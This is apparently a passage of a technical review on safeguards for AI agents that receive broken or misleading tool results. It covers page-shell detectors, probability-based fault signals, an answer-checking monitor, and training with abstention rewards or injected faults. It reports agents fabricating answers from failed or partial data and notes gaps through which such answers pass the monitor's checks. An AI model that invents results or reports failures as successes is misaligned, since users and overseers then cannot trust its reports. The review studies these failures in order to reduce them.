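Another detector builds on the soft-404 test described earlier and compares the page with the site's response to a made-up address. Let A and B be the sets of three-word sequences in the two texts. Their similarity is

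|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is 1 if the texts share all their sequences and 0 if they share none. This works only on sites that answer a made-up address with a 200.

Zhang then combined the rules and tuned them on separate sites, allowing them to flag at most 5% of usable responses there. The best combination flags a response if it redirected to the homepage, has a similarity of at least 0.3 or contains fewer than 930 characters. It doesn't use the block phrases because they added nothing.

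Three more detectors examine the content. The first uses the language model Qwen3-32B to identify the type of page. The second is a text classifier, a small statistical model that uses words, letter sequences and the same measurements as the rules. The third is the small language model Qwen3-1.7B, which Zhang trained for this task.

| Detector | Unusable responses caught | Unusable pages caught | Usable pages flagged |
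|---|---|---|---|
| Block phrases | 6% | 9% | 2% |
| Redirect to the homepage | 10% | 6% | 0% |
| Block check of crawl4ai, an open-source crawler | 25% | 25% | 2% |
| Similarity to a made-up address | 35% | 7% | 3% |
| Text length | 76% | 81% | 7% |
| Combined rules | 86% | 79% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 50% | 6% |
| Text classifier | 91% | 87% | 13% |
| Trained Qwen3-1.7B | 82% | 82% | 13% |

The test used 99 unusable and 195 usable responses from the reviewed sample. Of the unusable responses, 31 were to requests for addresses that Zhang had made up, and the second column leaves these out. On real pages, checking text length alone worked about as well as the combined rules. The other two rules mainly catch responses to requests for addresses that don't exist, so they are most useful for an agent that tends to invent addresses.

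The text classifier caught the most unusable pages, but it flagged more than twice as many usable pages as the combined rules. It flagged 27% of the usable sources cited in ExpertQA. When Zhang adjusted the thresholds so that each detector flagged 5% of the usable responses in this sample, the combined rules caught 84% of the unusable ones, the trained Qwen model 76% and the text classifier 69%. Qwen3-32B did poorly because it mistook two thirds of the shells for content.

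Even a false-alarm rate near 5% produces many wrong flags, because most pages are usable. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pages are unusable. The combined rules would flag about 158 of them and about 45 of the 800 usable pages, so 22% of the flags would be wrong. For the text classifier, 38% would be wrong. A museum page that contains only opening hours and three prices could easily have fewer than 930 characters, so a tool should recheck a flagged page rather than discard it.

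### When to render

The obvious way to recheck a page is to load it in a browser. Zhang simulated several policies on 920 pages that returned status 200, using the automatic labels and the static and rendered fetches already collected.

| Policy | Content obtained | Unusable static page passed on | Rendered, still no content | Average time per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never render | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0% | 2.5 s |
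| Render everything | 80.3% | 0% | 19.7% | 20.6 s |
| Render if the combined rules flag the page | 81.4% | 7.8% | 10.8% | 5.8 s |
| Render if the text classifier flags it | 81.6% | 6.4% | 12.0% | 6.6 s |
| Render if the trained Qwen model flags it | 81.8% | 6.2% | 12.0% | 6.7 s |

The combined rules flagged about a fifth of the pages. Rendering only those pages produced slightly more content than rendering every page, because some pages load properly only in a static fetch. It also took less than a third of the time.

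The 0% for rendering everything is misleading because it counts only unusable static pages that the tool passes on, and a browser can also receive a bot check or a shell. The fourth column, the remainder after the two before it, shows that nearly a fifth of the pages gave no content even after rendering. A tool that renders everything and checks nothing would pass these failures to the agent as successes. Selective rendering at least identifies which pages looked suspicious, so the tool can also check their rendered text and report a failure if the content is still missing.

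The combined rules missed 14 unusable responses in the reviewed sample. Nine were shells with enough menu or licence text to exceed 930 characters, such as a sports page whose scores had not loaded. Three were error pages or pages other than the one requested, and the other two were a bot check and an incomplete page.

The unusable pages that the rules miss can distort results. In Zhang's study of citations that seem to have lost their support, the combined rules lowered the apparent drift rate from 21.9% to 10.2%, but removing every page labelled unusable lowered it to 5.8%. The rules also miss last year's price list, or a real page that answers a different request, because they don't compare the content with the agent's question.

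### Signals as the result enters the conversation

The model that runs the agent has more context for judging a result because it sees the tool's description and the whole conversation. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) measured the model's probabilities directly to look for signs of a faulty result when the model receives it. The declared status line tested by Sethi and colleagues also applies at this point, but it relies on what the model writes.

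A language model can calculate how likely it finds any given text. For a tool result x with |x| tokens and a context c, the average surprise per token is

S(x, c) = −(1 / |x|) log P(x | c)

They calculated this twice, once with only the tool's description as context (S₀) and once with the conversation added (S₁). The difference, G = S₁ − S₀, measures how much the conversation helps predict the result. It is normally negative because names and numbers from earlier messages reappear in the result. A result that contradicts the conversation should move G closer to zero.

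The experiment used Qwen3-8B and customer-service tasks from a simulated shop. In each of 53 tasks, the researchers replaced the result of one order-lookup call with up to three alternatives: an error message, a false but permitted order status, or a well-formed payment identifier that did not belong to the customer. They compared each altered result with the correct one from the same task.

| Altered result | S₀ rose | G rose | Most likely next action changed |
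|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 53 of 53 | 45 of 53 | 15 of 22 |
| False order status | 25 of 46 | 26 of 46 | 6 of 20 |
| False payment identifier | 18 of 37 | 30 of 37 | 0 of 16 |

The last column covers only tasks in which the model was not already almost certain of its next action.

The error message was easy to identify from the tool's description alone. The false payment identifier stood out only when the correct one had appeared earlier in the conversation. G rose in 30 of those 31 cases and in none of the other six. The false order status did not change either measure consistently, since noticing it often required reasoning about the shop's rules.

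The false status was the hardest fault to detect, and it was the more dangerous of the two false values because it pushed the model towards acting without a check. When an error message changed the model's most likely next action, the new action was usually to read the data again (16 of 28 changes, counting later steps too). After a false status, none of the 15 changes led to another reading, and nine led to an action that would alter the shop's records.

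This is an early step towards a safeguard. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues compared each faulty result with its correct version, which a deployed agent doesn't have. They set no threshold for raising an alarm, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with Zhang's. They made the model follow a fixed sequence of actions, so the results don't show how its tasks would have ended. To use this method, an operator would need access to the model's token probabilities, which is simple with an open model but often impossible with a commercial one.

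The results suggest that a contradiction in a web page is easiest to spot when the correct value is already in the conversation. If a search result gives the museum's price as €12 and the fetched page lists €9, the conflict may be measurable, but there is no conflict to measure if the outdated page is the only source. The researchers expect an irrelevant result to raise G as well, but did not test one.

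### Checks on the answer

Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that supervises the agents in their experiment with faulty tools. It does two jobs. Once an error has appeared, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews the run after every step and can send the agent a correction, up to five times per run. For example, it may tell the agent to stop repeating a call that will never work. When the agent submits its answer, the monitor applies up to four checks:

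1. **Grounding.** A program extracts the main values from the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool result.
2. **Restatement.** If the answer contains no value that the program can check, the monitor asks the agent to state its result again.
3. **Recalculation.** For sums, averages and counts, the program repeats the calculation on the rows the agent retrieved and rejects a different result. This happens before the grounding check can reject anything, because a correct total need not appear in any tool result.
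4. **Drift.** A language model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

A rejection comes with an instruction, and the agent may revise its answer once.

The first three checks use ordinary code because an earlier version, which used a language model to judge whether the answer was fabricated, worked badly. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The model also lacked the correct answer, so its judgments were guesses.

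| Version | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated, partial data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 38.3% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% | 32.1% |
| Without the drift check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% | 40.7% |

The full monitor reduced fabrication for all four agents. Correct answers rose from about 19% to 39% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 33% to 55% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 68% to 74% for DeepSeek-V4. For Claude Haiku 4.5, fabrication fell by 6.9 percentage points, but correct answers also fell by 5.7 points, so the monitor is worth using with that agent only if a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one.

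It is unclear how much of this comes from checking answers. The monitor's model is stronger than any of the agents, and its advice during a run may have helped them find another route to the data. Kaynar and colleagues describe the weaker variant only as having the drift check switched off, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the final checks from that of the supervision. The supervision also accounts for most of the added model calls, averaging 6.4 per run, while the agents took 11 steps. The final checks added at most one more call.

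Both jobs can fail when the data is partial. The monitor engages only after an error, and a truncated result doesn't produce one, so the monitor didn't act in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. Even if it had, the final checks would have had difficulty catching the fault. In the earlier revenue example, recalculating from the same half of the rows would give the same wrong total. To catch this mistake, the program would need independent evidence of whether the data is complete, such as the number of rows in the file or the full length of the page.

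The grounding check would also be weaker on the web than in these tests. It rejects an answer only if none of its main values appears in a tool result, so an answer with one real number and several invented ones can pass. A number can also come from the wrong page, as it often did in the search experiment by Chandradevan and colleagues. If an agent is asked for one museum's ticket price and reports another's, the answer passes because that price appears in a tool result.

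The recalculation misread some tasks that asked for a converted total and rejected correct answers to them, so a corrected version might do better than the results in the table.

### Training an agent to abstain

Reinforcement learning for search agents often gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Like the accuracy-only scores described at the start, this favours guessing over admitting that there is not enough information. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for abstaining.

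The size of this reward matters. If an answer has probability p of being right and abstaining earns r, answering pays off only when p > r. A fixed r treats easy and hard questions alike, so they made r depend on the question. They first measured how often the model answered each training question correctly without abstaining. With p as that share, the basic reward for abstaining is

r = 1 − p^γ

where p counts as at least 0.05, and γ, which they call the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. A smaller γ lowers the reward and so encourages the agent to try. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns 0.45 on a question the model gets right 5% of the time, 0.13 at 50% and 0.02 at 90%. The training program lowers these rewards when the model abstains more often than expected and raises them when it abstains less often.

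Qwen2.5-7B first learned from 5,000 example searches by a stronger model. It then trained on 5,000 questions that take several steps to answer, with a working search tool for Wikipedia. The table averages the results over three sets of questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% | 64.9% |
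| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 13.3% | 74.7% |
| By question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% | 66.2% |
| By question, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% | 73.8% |

With γ = 0.2, the share of wrong answers fell by about 16 percentage points and the share of correct answers by only 2.3. The fixed reward of 0.2 led to nearly the same share of wrong answers but lowered the share of correct answers by 6.4 points. The advantage over a fixed reward shrinks for very cautious agents, as the rows for 0.8 and γ = 1 show.

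When the model started without the example searches, even a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining made it abstain on 99.9% of the questions. Early in training, a small certain reward is probably worth more than a search that rarely succeeds. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data was not a reliable substitute for the new reward. When they made up 30% of the training questions, the model abstained on 52.2% of the test questions if it had started without the examples, and on 1.8% if it had started with them.

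The method may not carry over to failed fetches. Suppose an agent normally finds the museum's price nine times out of ten, but this time the site sends a bot check. The question counts as easy, so abstaining would get a reward of only about 0.02, and a guess with a 5% chance of being right would get more. *BAPO* (2026), a related method, rewards "I don't know" only if none of the model's attempts at the same question succeeded. It would give an agent no credit for reporting a blocked page if another attempt got through. To reward honesty about tool failures, the training program would have to account for what the tools returned in each attempt.

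### Keeping broken tools out of training

Tool failures can also distort training. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the agent usually tries each question several times, and the program compares the rewards. If a page fails to load and the attempt earns nothing, the program discourages the agent's earlier choices, even if they were good. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* warns that such failures make it nearly impossible to tell a weak agent from an unstable tool.

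Most developers respond by making the tools more reliable. Tongyi's training system stores results for reuse, retries after timeouts and switches to backup services. *SearchArt* (2026) describes a similar system, which also deletes quotation marks from search queries because quoted queries often produced empty results. *OpenWebRL* (2026), which trains browser agents on live sites, retries the first page load and can exclude sites that repeatedly fail or block automation. It also records why each attempt ended, so developers can distinguish the model's mistakes from failures in the environment.

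Identifying whether the agent or the tool caused an error solves the problem only if the reward reflects it. *ModalSearcher* (2026) trains an agent to search with text and images, and ends an attempt after three rounds of errors in a row. The attempt earns 0.1 if the agent caused the errors, for instance with malformed calls, and 0 if the tool did. Both kinds of attempt stay in the comparison with the others. Suppose the other five attempts average 0.64. The attempt with malformed calls then scores 0.54 below them and the one with a broken tool scores 0.64 below, so training discourages the second slightly more, even though the agent wasn't at fault.

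Developers also choose which parts of a recorded run the model should imitate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, stresses that the model should learn only from text the agent wrote, never from the tools' output. Otherwise, developers would accidentally teach the model to fabricate plausible page contents instead of fetching the page, and the usual measure of training progress would still improve.

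*ModalSearcher* discards example runs that contain failed calls. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) reports that its model learned from runs in which failed calls stayed visible, but was not trained to imitate those calls. The second approach seems better suited to unreliable tools because the model can still learn from the recovery that follows a failure.

### Breaking tools on purpose

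Some developers add faults to training so that agents get practice with unreliable tools, as Chen and colleagues did when they trained Qwen3-4B in BENCH2ROBUST. LongCat's developers started with mild faults and added harder ones as the model learned to handle them, but kept every task solvable. These faults included failed calls, inconsistent responses, partial results and unclear instructions from users.

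| Test | Trained without faults | Trained with faults |
|---|---|---|
| VitaBench (deliveries, shops and travel) | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench with faults | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-bench with faults | 62.2 | 67.1 |

Training with faults did not lower scores on fault-free tests. But even after this training, faults cut the VitaBench score by almost a third.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) used much the same method on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in *Learning to Act under Noise*. They put faults into at most half of the attempts and made the faults harder once the success rates with and without them were less than five points apart. Scores on AgentNoiseBench were 1.25 to 7 points higher than with the same training method without faults, depending on the model and the type of task. Several of the same researchers built that benchmark, so its faults may be more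 like the training faults than faults on the open web are.

In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 177,700 tool results from recorded runs on nine benchmarks, found 24,510 errors and sorted these into eight families. They then inserted errors from all eight in roughly equal numbers, so that the agent also practised on rare ones. The errors are realistic because they come from recorded runs, but they exclude faults that the tools did not report as errors, which are harder to handle.

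The two teams also score attempts with faults differently. Chen, Cai and colleagues compare these attempts only with each other, so the agent isn't penalised for bad luck. Dong and colleagues compare all attempts at a question together, partly to stop those with faults from forming a separate comparison group. Both teams report gains, but neither result settles which method is better.

Too many faults can harm training. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model tolerated occasional messages that a tool was unavailable, but it learned more slowly and less steadily when 10% of calls failed. Training on one kind of fault may still help with another. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) reports that a model of the same size, trained on altered inputs but never on tools that fail during a task, recovered about 27% of the performance it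 had lost to such failures. The paper suggests that the model had learned to keep retrying, which would help with a timeout but not with a bot check.

### What each safeguard costs

| Safeguard | What it can compare | Extra cost in use | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on the page | The page, its address and a made-up address on the same site | A rendered fetch for about a fifth of pages | About 6% of usable pages |
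| Probabilities on arrival | The result, the tool's description and the conversation | Two calculations per result | Not measured |
| Monitor | The agent's steps, its answer and all tool results | About six model calls per run | Some correct answers rejected, number not reported |
| Training to abstain | Whatever the agent has in its conversation | None after training | 2.3 points fewer correct answers |
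| Training with faults | Whatever the agent has in its conversation | None after training | Not measured, but no loss on tests without faults |

An operator can make the page rules strict but should be more careful with the monitor and with abstention, because their false alarms can do more harm. When a rule wrongly flags a page, the user waits about 20 seconds longer. When the monitor wrongly rejects an answer, the agent has to revise it once, and if the agent changes a correct answer, the user gets a worse one. An agent that wrongly abstains withholds an answer it could have given, much as a search tool does when it wrongly refuses to return passages.

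The page rules can also make the later safeguards more useful. The monitor stayed inactive in most runs with partial data because there was no error to trigger it, and most of the training faults came with an error message. If the fetch tool recognises a shell or a cut-off page and reports it as a failure, that error can trigger the monitor, and the agent faces the kind of fault it was trained on.
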